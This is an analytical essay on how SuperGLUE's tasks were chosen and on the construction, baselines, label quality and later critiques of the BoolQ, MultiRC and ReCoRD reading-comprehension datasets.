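Wang and colleagues kept RTE and the Winograd schemas from GLUE because they were its two hardest tasks. By then, the best systems had approached or passed human performance on the tasks with plenty of training data, but people were still clearly ahead on some of the tasks with the least data.

Even so, the best systems were catching up with people on both. By mid-2019 the top score on RTE was 86.3 per cent, 7.3 points below people. On WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, it was 90.4 per cent, against about 96 for people, a gap of less than 6 points and smaller than the one that ruled out Query Well-Formedness. Wang and colleagues argued that the remaining gaps would be relatively difficult to close, but they could have argued the same for some of the tasks they rejected.

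The same task has the largest gap in SuperGLUE between people and the baseline, 35.7 points, but the baseline is a plain BERT trained on 554 examples. It scored 64.3 per cent on WSC, slightly below the majority baseline of 65.1, so it had learned nothing useful. The systems that reached 90.4 on WNLI had trained on many extra pronoun problems, and Liu, Huang and colleagues later showed how much the format of the question matters. Most of the 35.7-point gap therefore probably comes from BERT's simple set-up, and the gap greatly overstates how far the best methods of 2019 were behind people.

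The other gaps also shrink, though less, when human scores are compared with those of the best system known at the time. COPA's gap falls from 26.2 points to 15.6, ReCoRD's from 19.9 to 17.6 and BoolQ's from 10.0 to 8.6.

SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd data is better built than WNLI, GLUE's version. It marks the pronoun and the noun, and it fixes the fault in WNLI's development set by keeping each sentence in only one of the training, development and test sets. The system still judges one candidate at a time.

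### Selecting tasks that BERT fails

A suite of tasks that BERT does badly on may reflect BERT's particular weaknesses. Another model might do badly on some of the rejected tasks and well on some of the selected ones. For example, BERT was pre-trained on pairs of text segments. If this is why it did well on sentence-pair tasks, then some of those tasks were rejected because they suited its pre-training, whether or not they were good tests of understanding.

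An extra round of training on MNLI closed almost half of BERT's gap on CB and a third of its gap on RTE, so these two tasks had passed the screening partly because they had too few labelled examples. The team intended this to some extent, because it wanted to encourage better ways of adapting a pre-trained model with little data. Three of the eight tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples.

Bowman describes a related danger in adversarial filtering, a more extreme method in which researchers use current models to help select examples that those models get wrong. He warns that such a benchmark could encourage models that are "different but not better", because a new model could score higher just by making different mistakes from the models used in the filtering.

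SuperGLUE is less exposed to this, because the team accepted or rejected whole tasks and did not use BERT to pick the examples within them. Several of the datasets, including COPA (2011) and the Winograd schemas (2012), are also much older than BERT, so nobody could have written them to exploit its weaknesses. The human baseline also gives some protection by excluding tasks that are hard only because their labels are unreliable.

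A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the tasks were chosen for any deeper reason than being "more difficult". The team replied that it had looked for difficulty and variety among existing tasks that other researchers had already vetted. It had not started from a list of skills, because the field has no standard list and most tasks need several skills at once. It could still say what most of the tasks were meant to test, such as reasoning about causes in COPA and word meaning in context in WiC.

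This is reasonable for a suite whose first purpose was to restore headroom. But the link between the eight tasks and "general-purpose language understanding" is fairly loose, since different proposals or a different screening model could have produced a different suite.

The headroom did not last long either. By 2020 Bowman had concluded that pre-trained models, especially those given an extra round of training as BERT++ was, outperformed non-expert people on nearly all established language understanding tasks. He doubted that anyone could soon build another suite in the style of GLUE, and asked whether models were improving faster than researchers could make hard tests. As one remedy, he considered building much larger datasets of hard examples, with human scores above 99 per cent and at least 100,000 test questions, to distinguish even between nearly perfect systems. He thought this was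 possible but would be slow, expensive and risky.

### Submission rules and the test for gender bias

Besides limiting uploads and the use of test questions, SuperGLUE's rules restrict the data teams can use and require citations. Teams must use the suite's own copies of the datasets, because other public copies sometimes divide the examples differently, and a SuperGLUE test question could appear with its answer in another copy's training set. For WiC, teams may not use the labelled example sentences in WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, because the dataset's answers were derived from them. Teams must also cite the datasets they use, including the eight in the suite, so that their creators get credit.

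Wang and colleagues advise against using the data outside research. The texts contain social biases, such as associations between ethnicity and occupation, and a system that learns these biases may score higher as a result.

The team kept GLUE's diagnostic set and added a second one, Winogender, to look for gender bias. Each example has a sentence with "he" or "she" and a second sentence that states whom the pronoun refers to, and the system decides whether the second follows from the first. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both examples.

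The parity score means little without the accuracy, because a program that always gives the same answer would score 100. BERT scored 97.8 for parity, but its accuracy was 51.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. People scored 99.3 for parity and 99.7 for accuracy.

The set covers only one kind of bias and leaves out gender-neutral "they", so a good result does not show that a model is unbiased. A bad result is more informative. According to Bowman, T5, a Google model that came close to the human score on SuperGLUE, was ten times as likely as people to be misled by irrelevant gender cues. Given the human gender parity score, T5 would be misled on about 7 pairs in 100.

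### The late arrival of BoolQ and ReCoRD

Wang and colleagues do not publish a full list of the proposals, and they explain few of their individual choices. They give three reasons for choosing MultiRC over the many other question-answering datasets, one being that its questions require facts from several sentences. For BoolQ and ReCoRD, they describe what each dataset contains and how SuperGLUE scores it, but not why they chose it. Readers can only infer that both met the six criteria and had enough headroom.

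The reviews show that neither BoolQ nor ReCoRD was in the paper as first submitted. One reviewer listed six tasks, RTE, CB, COPA, MultiRC, WiC and WSC, and approved of the small number because it might lead researchers to study each dataset in more depth. The appendix fits this, since only its later version has instructions for crowdworkers on BoolQ. According to the final paper, every task that did not come from GLUE came from the public call. If that includes BoolQ and ReCoRD, the team must have had them among the original proposals and left them out at first.

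The addition is surprising because the team had told the reviewers that it had been hesitant to add tasks similar to ones it already had, citing the large number of question-answering datasets as an example. The final suite included two more question-answering datasets, although the reviewers had not asked for more reading comprehension. The summary of the decision, also published by NeurIPS (2019), mentions possible "shortcomings with the datasets and tasks" but names none.

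The team probably didn't add BoolQ and ReCoRD for extra headroom. On the final scores, the average gap between people and BERT++ is 19.4 points for the original six tasks and 18.3 for all eight, and BoolQ has one of the smallest gaps in the suite. The team may have wanted more training data, since ReCoRD has far more examples than any of the original six tasks. One reviewer had said that small datasets would make pre-training even more important and might narrow the range of methods people tried. But the team had defended the small datasets in its reply, so this is only a guess.

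The two additions did change what the overall score measures: the share of reading comprehension went from one sixth to three eighths.

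## BoolQ, built from yes/no search queries

BoolQ (short for "Boolean questions") has about 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built it from questions that people had typed into Google. Nobody had told these people what to ask about, or even to ask a yes/no question, and they presumably didn't know the answers.

### From a search query to a labelled example

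Clark and colleagues started with anonymised queries. They kept those that were long enough and began with one of 13 words, such as "is", "did", "can" or "would", and dropped any query for which Google did not return a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then took each remaining query through three steps:

1. Before seeing the Wikipedia page, the annotator decides whether the question is clear, unambiguous and about a fact. "Is chess a fun game?", one of the sample queries in the team's conference talk, asks for an opinion and so should fail.
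2. The annotator searches the article for a passage with enough information to answer the question, or marks the question as unanswerable.
3. The annotator answers yes or no.

About 13,000 questions came from this process. The other 3,000 came from Natural Questions, an earlier Google dataset collected in much the same way. Only about 1 per cent of the questions in that dataset are yes/no. Clark and colleagues put all 3,000 in the training set, where they make up about a third of the examples.

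BoolQ gives a system only the chosen passage, which averages 108 tokens, because different parts of an article can support different answers and existing entailment models could handle a text of that length. This makes the task easier than answering a real search query, since someone has already found the right paragraph. Every passage is also supposed to contain the answer to its question, so "unanswerable" is never the correct response.

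### Why unprompted questions need inference

For datasets such as MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and write a hypothesis. Clark and colleagues argue that crowdworkers given this task tend to write statements that need only surface-level reasoning. Their talk gives the example of a sentence about the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team that has reached the Stanley Cup finals once, in 2016, and lost to Pittsburgh. A crowdworker might write that the Sharks lost to Pittsburgh, which nearly repeats the sentence. A Google user asked whether the Sharks had ever won the cup. The answer is no, but to work that out a reader has to combine the Sharks' loss in their only finals with the fact that a team can win the cup only in the finals.

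The team sorted a sample of BoolQ questions by the reasoning they require:

| Type of reasoning | Share | Example question | Answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7% | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? | Yes: he "was inducted" in 2015. |
| By example | 11.8% | Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? | Yes: three of them supply the state. |
| Factual reasoning | 8.5% | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? | No: it is filmed in Toronto. |
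| Implicit | 8.5% | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? | No: aircraft designers try to bring the two close together. |
| Missing mention | 6.6% | Did Mickey Rourke win an Oscar for *The Wrestler*? | No: the passage gives him only a nomination. |
| Other inference | 25.9% | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? | No: the inland taipan's venom is the most toxic. |

The Rourke question shows that some of this inference is loose. The passage lists a Golden Globe, a BAFTA and an Academy Award nomination, but doesn't rule out that he went on to win the Oscar. A reader concludes that he didn't because a text that lists his awards would surely have included that one. This inference is sensible but not strict entailment, and by the standard of the Christopher Reeve example in RTE, the passage leaves the question open.

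Clark and colleagues suggest three reasons why about 61 per cent of the questions need more than paraphrase. First, people who want a simple fact usually ask for it directly, such as when Obama was born, and rarely ask a yes/no question, such as whether he was born in 1962. Second, negation is rare in both the questions and the passages, so answering "no" usually requires seeing that one positive statement rules out another. Third, the annotators only had to answer the questions, and a question like the one about static pressure is fairly easy to answer but would take some ingenuity to invent.

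These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the comparison is indirect. The team did not sort questions written on request into the same six types, so the table shows that answering BoolQ questions takes a lot of inference, but not how much more than other datasets require. The team updated the dataset after this analysis, so the shares may be slightly out of date.

### Checks for shortcuts, and the baselines

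About 62 per cent of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", which makes it better balanced than the yes/no questions in QuAC, where the figure is 80 per cent. The share ranges from 54.5 per cent for sports to 87.5 per cent for fictional events, so "yes" is the better guess for every topic. Counting the words that the question and passage share also did no better than always guessing "yes".

Clark and colleagues also trained BERT on the questions without the passages, and on the passages without the questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. For the last four rows, the team trained five versions of each model and reported the version that did best on the development set, so the test scores are the fairer measure.

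| System | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62.2 | 62.3 |
| BERT, question only | 64.5 | – |
| BERT, passage only | 66.7 | – |
| Recurrent network | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Recurrent network, trained on MNLI first | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| BERT (large) | 78.1 | 76.7 |
| BERT (large), trained on MNLI first | 82.2 | 80.4 |

The answer is hard to predict from the question alone and easier to predict from the passage alone, perhaps because plain introductory paragraphs tend to go with "yes". On the development set, a model that sees only the passage beats the majority baseline by 4.6 points, and the full BERT model beats it by 15.9. Passage style could therefore account for up to about 29% of BERT's gain, and the rest seems to require relating the passage to the question.

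The last row uses the same recipe as BERT++, the stronger baseline of Wang and colleagues, which scored 79.0. Picking the best of five versions may explain some of the difference.

### Why entailment data helped more than question-answering data

Clark and colleagues tested whether training on other reading comprehension tasks helps most with BoolQ. They trained a recurrent network on one other dataset, then fine-tuned it on BoolQ. Without the extra dataset, the network averaged 69.6 per cent on the development set.

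| First training set | What it teaches | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | Multiple-choice questions about stories and essays | 68.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Telling a correct answer from a decoy | 69.8 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 71.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer | 71.4 |
| Natural Questions | Which paragraph contains the answer | 72.8 |
| SNLI | Entailment between short captions | 73.2 |
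| MNLI | Entailment across many kinds of text | 75.6 |

The team attributes MNLI's advantage to the contradictions it contains. A model trained on QNLI or Natural Questions learns to tell relevant text from irrelevant text. That skill is of limited use in BoolQ, because annotators chose every passage for its relevance. The model has to learn whether a relevant passage supports a "yes" or rules it out, which is close to telling entailment from contradiction.

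To test the idea, the team removed one label at a time from MNLI. Without the neutral examples, the recurrent network still reached 74.8, but without the contradictions it fell to 72.9. Each version had a third less data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The effect was larger for BERT. It scored 82.2 on the development set with all of MNLI and 78.4 without the contradictions, barely above the 78.1 it reached with no MNLI at all. Removing the entailment examples hurt the recurrent network about as much as removing the contradictions, so the benefit probably comes from the contrast between the two labels.

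Similarity to BoolQ's format mattered surprisingly little. RACE has questions about whole passages, as BoolQ does, while MNLI has pairs of short texts and no questions. In the team's early trials, rewriting BoolQ's questions as statements to make them more like MNLI did not help.

### How BoolQ fits SuperGLUE's criteria

Clark and colleagues announced in their talk that BoolQ would join SuperGLUE, but they gave no reasons for the choice either. The facts below are documented, but it is an inference that they explain the choice.

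- Substance: most of the questions need some reasoning about an English text, according to the team's own analysis.
- Difficulty: people led BERT++ by 10 points. Film, television, music, nature and sport account for over half of the questions, so most need no specialist knowledge.
- Automatic scoring: each answer is yes or no, so a program only has to count matches. Wang and colleagues took over accuracy as the measure from the original work.
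- Existing public data: TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the training set and the development set but no test set, which fits the preference for private test labels. "Existing" is a slight stretch, since the dataset and SuperGLUE both date from 2019 and other researchers had had little time to find faults in BoolQ.
- Simple format: BERT can take the question and passage as a pair of texts, just as it does for RTE.
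- Licence: Papers with Code, a catalogue of datasets, gives it as CC BY-SA 3.0, which allows reuse and redistribution with credit and on the same terms.

BoolQ's best fit is probably on format. It gave the suite questions about whole paragraphs without requiring a new kind of model.

### How reliable the labels are

Only one annotator labelled each example, because searching whole articles is expensive and the team preferred a larger dataset. To check quality, three of the paper's authors labelled 110 random examples and settled their disagreements by discussion. The dataset's labels matched theirs on 90 per cent of these examples. Of the 11 mismatches, six were ambiguous or debatable and five were errors where the annotator had misunderstood the passage.

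The label on one of the paper's examples also looks debatable. The question is whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK, and the label is "yes" because of the Great Storm of 1987. The passage describes that storm as an extratropical cyclone, but meteorologists reserve "hurricane" for tropical cyclones.

A system that always gave the answer the three authors had agreed on would match 99 of the 110 labels, so 90 per cent is a rough ceiling for a careful reader. Because the sample is small, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 110), or 2.9 points, and a range of two standard errors either way puts the ceiling anywhere from about 84 to 96 per cent.

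The six debatable cases also make it less exact. A reader who happened to agree with the annotator on all six would miss only the five errors and score 95.5, while one who agreed on three would score 92.7.

Wrong labels distort scores below the ceiling as well. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and a system gives the right answer with probability *a* whether or not the label is wrong, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

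The second term is needed because a wrong answer to a wrongly labelled yes/no question counts as correct. With *e* at 0.1, the best BERT model's score of 80.4 corresponds to a true accuracy of 88 per cent, and SuperGLUE's human score of 89.0, from a majority vote of five crowdworkers, corresponds to almost 99. On this reading, the crowdworkers were nearly perfect, and label noise made the gap between people and machines look a fifth smaller than it was. But the assumption that labelling errors and system errors are independent is doubtful, since a confusing passage is likely to mislead both the annotator and the system.

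Clark and colleagues also give 90 per cent as human accuracy on BoolQ. This is the same figure from the same 110 examples, so it isn't independent evidence that people get a tenth of the questions wrong.

### What a score above the ceiling could mean

A score of 92 could mean that the true ceiling is higher than 90, which is well within the sample's margin of error. A system might also have learned the annotators' habits from the 9,427 training examples, such as when to answer "no" if the passage doesn't settle the question, and so match their answers in debatable cases. That would be closer to predicting annotators than to reading better than people do.

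To score well above 95, a system would probably have to reproduce some of the plain errors, which it could do if they follow a pattern. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes one possible pattern in other data. Two experts labelled texts independently and then discussed their disagreements, and 69.3 per cent of the resulting label changes were from positive to negative, apparently because contradictions are easy to miss at first. If BoolQ's single annotators missed contradictions in the same way, more of the errors would be wrong "yes" answers, and a system biased towards "yes" would score higher because of them. Clark and colleagues don't say which way their five errors went.

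The other possibility is that the system has seen the answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a likely case of this on other benchmarks. They looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official label, which suggests that the label is wrong. One reward model (a model that rates the answers of other models) agreed with these suspect labels 78 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for similar models. Either contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark could explain this, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

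There appears to be no such audit of BoolQ from 2025 or 2026. BoolQ is not among the seven benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study or the nine that experts reviewed for *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). However, the data released with the *Fantastic Bugs* project record whether each model got each question right, and the Stanford AIMS Lab lists BoolQ among the benchmarks included. Someone could therefore screen BoolQ for suspect labels with fairly little work.

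Correcting BoolQ's labels might be worthwhile, because Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, still offers BoolQ, and a few bad labels can greatly affect rankings when models score close to the maximum. Truong and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5 per cent were invalid. After the set was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. The share of plain errors in the BoolQ sample was similar, at 4.5 per cent.

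### The contrast sets of 2020

Even with perfect labels, an ordinary test set may contain the same regularities as the training set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tried to get around this by making small edits to test examples, usually ones that reverse the answer. One BoolQ passage says that the White House has been the residence of every US president since John Adams in 1800. Changing the question from whether the president lives there to whether George Washington lived there changes the answer from yes to no. A model that merely associates presidents with the White House would get the edited question wrong.

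One annotator wrote 339 new questions for 70 originals and another checked them. The smaller version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on BoolQ, scored 86.1 per cent on the original test and 71.1 per cent on the new questions. For 59 per cent of the originals, it correctly answered both the original and all the new questions written for it.

RoBERTa got about 98 of the new questions wrong, all of them in the 29 or so sets that it failed. It averaged more than three errors per failed set, and a set has nearly five new questions on average. In those sets it may have kept giving the same answer however the question changed.

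This is fair evidence that a good BoolQ score in 2020 overstated how closely the model read, but the size of the drop is uncertain. With only 70 passages and such concentrated errors, the 71.1 could easily be off by 10 points. Gardner and colleagues checked that people did nearly as well on the edited examples as on the originals for four of their ten datasets, but not for BoolQ. A researcher also wrote the new questions while looking at the passage, which BoolQ was designed to avoid, so they differ from the training questions in more than the edit.

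Some of the new labels may also be wrong. In one of the three published BoolQ examples, the edited question is whether the film *The Fate of the Furious* is "the first of multiple movies", and the given answer is "true". But the passage says that the ninth and tenth films are on their way, which would make this one the eighth.

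## MultiRC, built from questions that need several sentences

MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) has 9,872 questions about 871 paragraphs. Each question comes with a list of candidate answers, any number of which may be correct. Crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at the paragraph, unlike the people who wrote BoolQ's questions, who had not seen the passage. Their instructions were to ask only questions that could not be answered from a single sentence.

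Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, argued that simple programs did well on large reading datasets because the questions demanded little. They cited an estimate that only 12 per cent of SQuAD's questions need more than one sentence. MCTest, an earlier dataset of children's stories, labels some of its questions as multi-sentence, but when the team showed about 60 of these to crowdworkers, about half needed only one sentence. The team therefore added a separate check to its own procedure.

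### Seven kinds of text and four rounds of crowdsourcing

The paragraphs come from seven kinds of source:

| Source | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Fiction, including children's stories and film plots | 277 |
| Elementary school science textbooks | 153 |
| News | 121 |
| Wikipedia | 92 |
| Articles on society, law and justice | 91 |
| Reports on the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 72 |
| Articles on history and anthropology | 65 |

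Each paragraph has 6 to 18 sentences. A program rejected paragraphs with too few names, too few connecting words, or too few expressions that refer back to something already mentioned. These features tie sentences together, so a paragraph without them offers little material for a question that needs several sentences to answer.

Crowdworkers then did most of the work in four steps:

1. Five workers read each paragraph and write three to five questions each. For every question, they give a correct answer and list the sentences needed to reach it. The team drops questions that need fewer than two or more than four sentences.
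2. The team pairs each question with one listed sentence at a time and asks at least three workers whether that sentence alone answers it. No worker sees two sentences from the same paragraph. If a majority says yes for any of the sentences, the question fails.
3. Three workers write as many correct and incorrect answers as they can think of. The incorrect ones should be hard to dismiss, such as the names of other people in the paragraph.
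4. Three workers look for errors and mark the answers they consider correct. The team reviews the cases where they disagree with step 3.

In one example, from a film plot, Mary Murdock finds a bleeding man on the bumper of her jeep and hits him with a golf club. The reader later learns that a missing man is named Timothy Emser, that he survived, and that "he" stalks Mary. The question is who is stalking her. "Timothy" and "The man she hit" are both correct, and a reader has to connect several sentences to see that they refer to the same person.

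The second step was the hardest to get right. In a pilot study, the team repeated the workers' judgements. It agreed with 98 per cent of their judgements about the answer options, but with far fewer about whether one sentence was enough to answer the question. The team then encouraged workers who thought one sentence was enough to write down the answer. This improved the results considerably, perhaps because workers noticed that they didn't know it.

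The check still has two gaps. Workers saw only the sentences that the question's writer had listed, so another sentence in the paragraph might have answered the question on its own. They also judged the question before the answer options existed, and recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one. For example, the sentence in which "he" stalks Mary rules out two of the six options, "Timothy's girlfriend" and "Murdock" (Mary herself), even though it doesn't name the stalker.

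### SuperGLUE's three reasons for choosing it

Wang and colleagues liked that a question can have several correct answers, because a system then has to judge each option separately and, as in WNLI, can't just pick the most likely one. This format also provides many labelled decisions from little text, with more than 27,000 options from 456 paragraphs in the training set. The drawbacks are that options for the same paragraph are not independent evidence, and that every doubtful option affects the score, even if the question has a better one.

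They also wanted questions that draw on facts from several sentences. This makes it harder for systems to answer by finding the sentence most like the question and copying from it. Such questions also suit SuperGLUE's difficulty criterion, because they require connecting plain statements rather than specialist knowledge.

The last reason is format. The paragraph, question and candidate answer can go into the same kind of classifier as the other tasks, which is not possible with span extraction. Format also ruled out QuAC. Another advantage of MultiRC's format is that the answer need not appear in the text. Only 35 per cent of correct options appear word for word in their paragraph, so a span-extraction version would have lost most of them. For incorrect options the figure is 26 per cent, so copied wording is only a weak clue to the right answer.

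### Scoring when several answers are correct

The question about Susan's birthday party, whether her sick friend recovered, has these five options:

- Yes, she recovered (correct)
- No (incorrect)
- Yes (correct)
- No, she didn't recover (incorrect)
- Yes, she was at Susan's party (correct)

A system that marks only the first two correct options gets an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0 on this question. Its answers are also inconsistent, because all three correct options amount to "yes". This inconsistency can easily arise when a system judges each option alone.

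SuperGLUE uses F1a, which pools all the answer options in the dataset and computes F1 from a single precision and recall. Khashabi and colleagues also report F1m, which averages precision and recall separately over the questions and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Adding another question from the paper, about what children learn by playing games and sports, shows the difference. Suppose the system marks all three options as correct when only two are.

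| | Marked | Marked and correct | Correct in total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's friend | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Children's games | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Pooled | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The pooled row gives an F1a of 0.8. F1m is 0.83, because the average precision and the average recall are both 5/6. Pooling gives more weight to questions with many correct or marked options, while exact match counts every question equally. SuperGLUE averages F1a and exact match for the task's score.

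F1a penalizes systems only lightly for marking too many options as correct. If a share *p* of the options is correct, marking every option as correct gives a precision of *p*, a recall of 1 and an F1a of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The majority baseline of 61.1 that Wang and colleagues report corresponds to a *p* of 0.44. Most options are therefore incorrect, and a baseline that gave the most common answer would mark none as correct and score 0. The reported baseline must instead mark every option as correct.

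### The first baselines and the human score

Khashabi and colleagues tested several simple systems on part of the dataset. One, a search baseline, scores each answer option by how well some sentence in the dataset's paragraphs matches the question and that option. Another is a classifier that uses text lengths and shared words.

| | Development F1m | Development F1a | Test F1m | Test F1a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
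| Coin toss | 44.3 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| Search | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.8 | 53.9 |
| Word-overlap classifier | 66.1 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| People | 86.4 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 |

Comparing the search baseline and the classifier with a coin toss makes them look better than they are. Marking every option as correct gives an F1a of 59.9 on SuperGLUE's development set, about the same as the search baseline and not far below the classifier. This suggests that matching words helps a system very little, which is good for the dataset. BERT did better, with an F1a of 70.0 on SuperGLUE's test set, but it got only 24.0 per cent of the questions entirely right.

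Published human scores for MultiRC differ. The abstract by Khashabi and colleagues in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing papers, gives an F1 of 88.1, while the abstract in the paper itself gives 86.4 and SuperGLUE gives 81.8. The Anthology abstract also describes more than 6,500 questions on more than 1,000 paragraphs, which doesn't match the final dataset, while the paper's abstract describes about 6,000 questions on more than 800 paragraphs. The 88.1 figure therefore probably belongs to an earlier version of the data, although the paper's conclusion still gives "about 88%".

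The rest of the difference comes from the choice of measure and evaluation set. The 86.4 is F1m on the development set. F1a is 83.8 on the same set and 81.8 on the test set, which is the figure in SuperGLUE. The original paper doesn't report an exact match score for people. Wang and colleagues give 51.9, credit the human estimate to the original team, and note that it covers only part of their test set.

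People can judge most options correctly and still score only 51.9 on exact match, because one error makes the whole question count as wrong. SuperGLUE's test set has about 5.4 options per question. Someone who judged 89 per cent of the options correctly, with errors scattered at random, would get all of them right on 0.89^5.4, or about 53 per cent, of the questions.

The estimate probably also understates how well careful readers would do. It combines the answers of four native speakers, and the paper mentions no training for them. For the tasks where SuperGLUE's team measured human performance itself, workers first practised on up to 30 examples and could check their answers.

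### What the size figures count

SuperGLUE's table of tasks counts 5,100 training, 953 development and 1,800 test questions for MultiRC, but mislabels them as "answers". The 456 training, 83 development and 166 test "questions" in the caption are paragraphs.

*Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) lists 456, 83 and 332 documents for the original dataset, with 5,131, 953 and 3,788 questions. The first two document counts match those in SuperGLUE's caption, where the third is 166, half of 332.

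According to CogComp's *MultiRC* page, the team planned to release the test data in four stages so that researchers could not gradually fit their systems to it. The data from the first two stages became SuperGLUE's test set in May 2019.

### How many questions really need several sentences

These counts also show a problem with one of SuperGLUE's reasons for choosing MultiRC. Only 5,825 of the dataset's 9,872 questions are multi-sentence questions. Khashabi and colleagues say they exclude questions answerable from one sentence, but in a footnote they promise to release the ones that failed the check too. The training, development and test sets listed in *Evidence Sentence Extraction* add up to 9,872 questions, so they seem to include both kinds.

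SuperGLUE's version has 7,853 questions, about 2,000 more than the number of multi-sentence questions in the whole dataset. At least a quarter of its questions must therefore not be multi-sentence questions, and if it has the same mix as the whole dataset, the share is about 41 per cent. The fields that Hugging Face lists for SuperGLUE's version don't show which questions passed. The procedure was meant to produce only questions that require several sentences, but the benchmark also includes others.

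Experiments that alter the text support the same conclusion, though less decisively. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the exam questions in RACE and then on MultiRC, and tested it after removing or scrambling parts of the development set. The table shows the percentage of answer options the model judged correctly.

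| What the model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 78.0 |
| Sentences in random order | 75.6 |
| Words in random order within each sentence | 71.4 |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 67.9 |
| Question and options, without the paragraph | 61.7 |
| Options only | 57.2 |

Sugawara and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50 per cent, but a system that rejects every option would score about 57.2 on this set. That figure follows from the F1a of 59.9 for marking every option correct. Given only the options, the model does no better than a system that rejects them all, and adding the paragraph and question raises its score by 20.8 points.

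Given only the sentences most similar to the question, the model keeps about half of that gain, so many answer options don't require the rest of the paragraph. The loss of the other half is weaker evidence that the remaining options do require it, because the most similar sentences may not be the relevant ones and the model was trained on whole paragraphs. The small effect of reordering sentences is little evidence of whether a question needs several of them, since a reader can often combine two facts in either order. It does suggest that following a story matters less than one might expect in a dataset with so much fiction.

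Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, examined 50 questions from MultiRC's development set by hand. In 30 of them, the paragraph states the answer directly. Another 15 require reasoning about cause and effect, which was rare in the other five datasets they studied. None of the 50 requires a "bridge", their term for combining facts from different sentences through something that both mention. In HotpotQA, which was designed for such questions, 23 of 50 do.

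However, about 69 per cent of the MultiRC questions require the reader to work out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to. This may explain how a question can pass the team's check and still look like simple retrieval. If a sentence says that "he" left at noon, a worker who sees only that sentence can't tell whether it answers a question about Timothy. A reader with the whole paragraph only has to look one sentence back. The question does need two sentences, but it is much easier than one that requires combining separate facts.

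A model may not even need the pronouns to answer these questions. When Sugawara and colleagues removed all personal and possessive pronouns from the paragraphs, BERT's accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 77.4. The model apparently either inferred who was meant or answered without that information.

### Typos and disputed answers

Schlegel and colleagues judged the expected answer wrong in 5 of the 50 questions they sampled and debatable in another 14. Because the sample is so small, the true share of questions with a wrong or debatable answer could be anywhere from about 24 to 52 per cent. One author did the labelling and a second checked a fifth of it. They agreed only moderately on MultiRC, so the line between acceptable and debatable answers is also uncertain.

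Some of the debatable answers were less precise than the paragraph allowed. For others, it was unclear whether an option had to be a full answer or could be part of one. For example, the longer version of the question about children's games on CogComp's page has eleven options, including "to follow rules", "Learn to work together", "They learn to follow rules and work together" and "only learns to follow rules". The paragraph mentions both skills, so whether "to follow rules" is correct depends on how complete an answer has to be. The word "only" in the last of these looks like one worker's attempt to remove the ambiguity.

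This inconsistency is a side effect of allowing several correct answers. In a test with one correct option, a reader would choose the fullest answer and never have to decide whether partial ones count. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency may explain the fairly weak human score, which seems right, because two people can understand a paragraph equally well and still disagree about partial answers, and a single disagreement loses the exact match.

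MultiRC also has plainer faults. In *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT*, de Wynter and Perry (2020) describe Bort, a small model they developed at Amazon. They found a considerable number of typos in all parts of MultiRC, along with ambiguous answers and questions unrelated to the text. One question reads "After the Irish kings united, when did was Irish held in Dublin?" Such errors are surprising because the original team had used a spell-checker and corrected questions by hand. De Wynter and Perry's finding supports the other evidence, but they don't say how many typos they removed before training.

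There appears to be no audit of MultiRC from 2025 or 2026. A new one could start by comparing systems separately on the questions that passed the multi-sentence check and on those that didn't.

The faults make it hard to interpret a score above the human one. Bort reached an F1a of 83.7 and an exact match of 54.1, against 81.8 and 51.9 for people. As with BoolQ, a trained system can learn the annotators' habits, while the people in the human baseline had to guess, in this case about how the annotators treated partial answers. Bort's lead of about two points could come entirely from this advantage.

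## ReCoRD, built from news stories and filtered by machines and people

ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning Dataset) has about 120,000 cloze queries on some 80,000 short passages. A program made each query by deleting a name from a sentence in a news article, and the system being tested has to choose the missing name from those in the passage.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a program to generate the queries in *ReCoRD*, partly to avoid the biases of people who invent questions on request. They also wanted queries that a system could not answer by matching words. The program produced queries with little human effort, but many were easy or ambiguous, so the researchers filtered them twice, first with a reading model and then with crowdworkers.

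### From an article to a query

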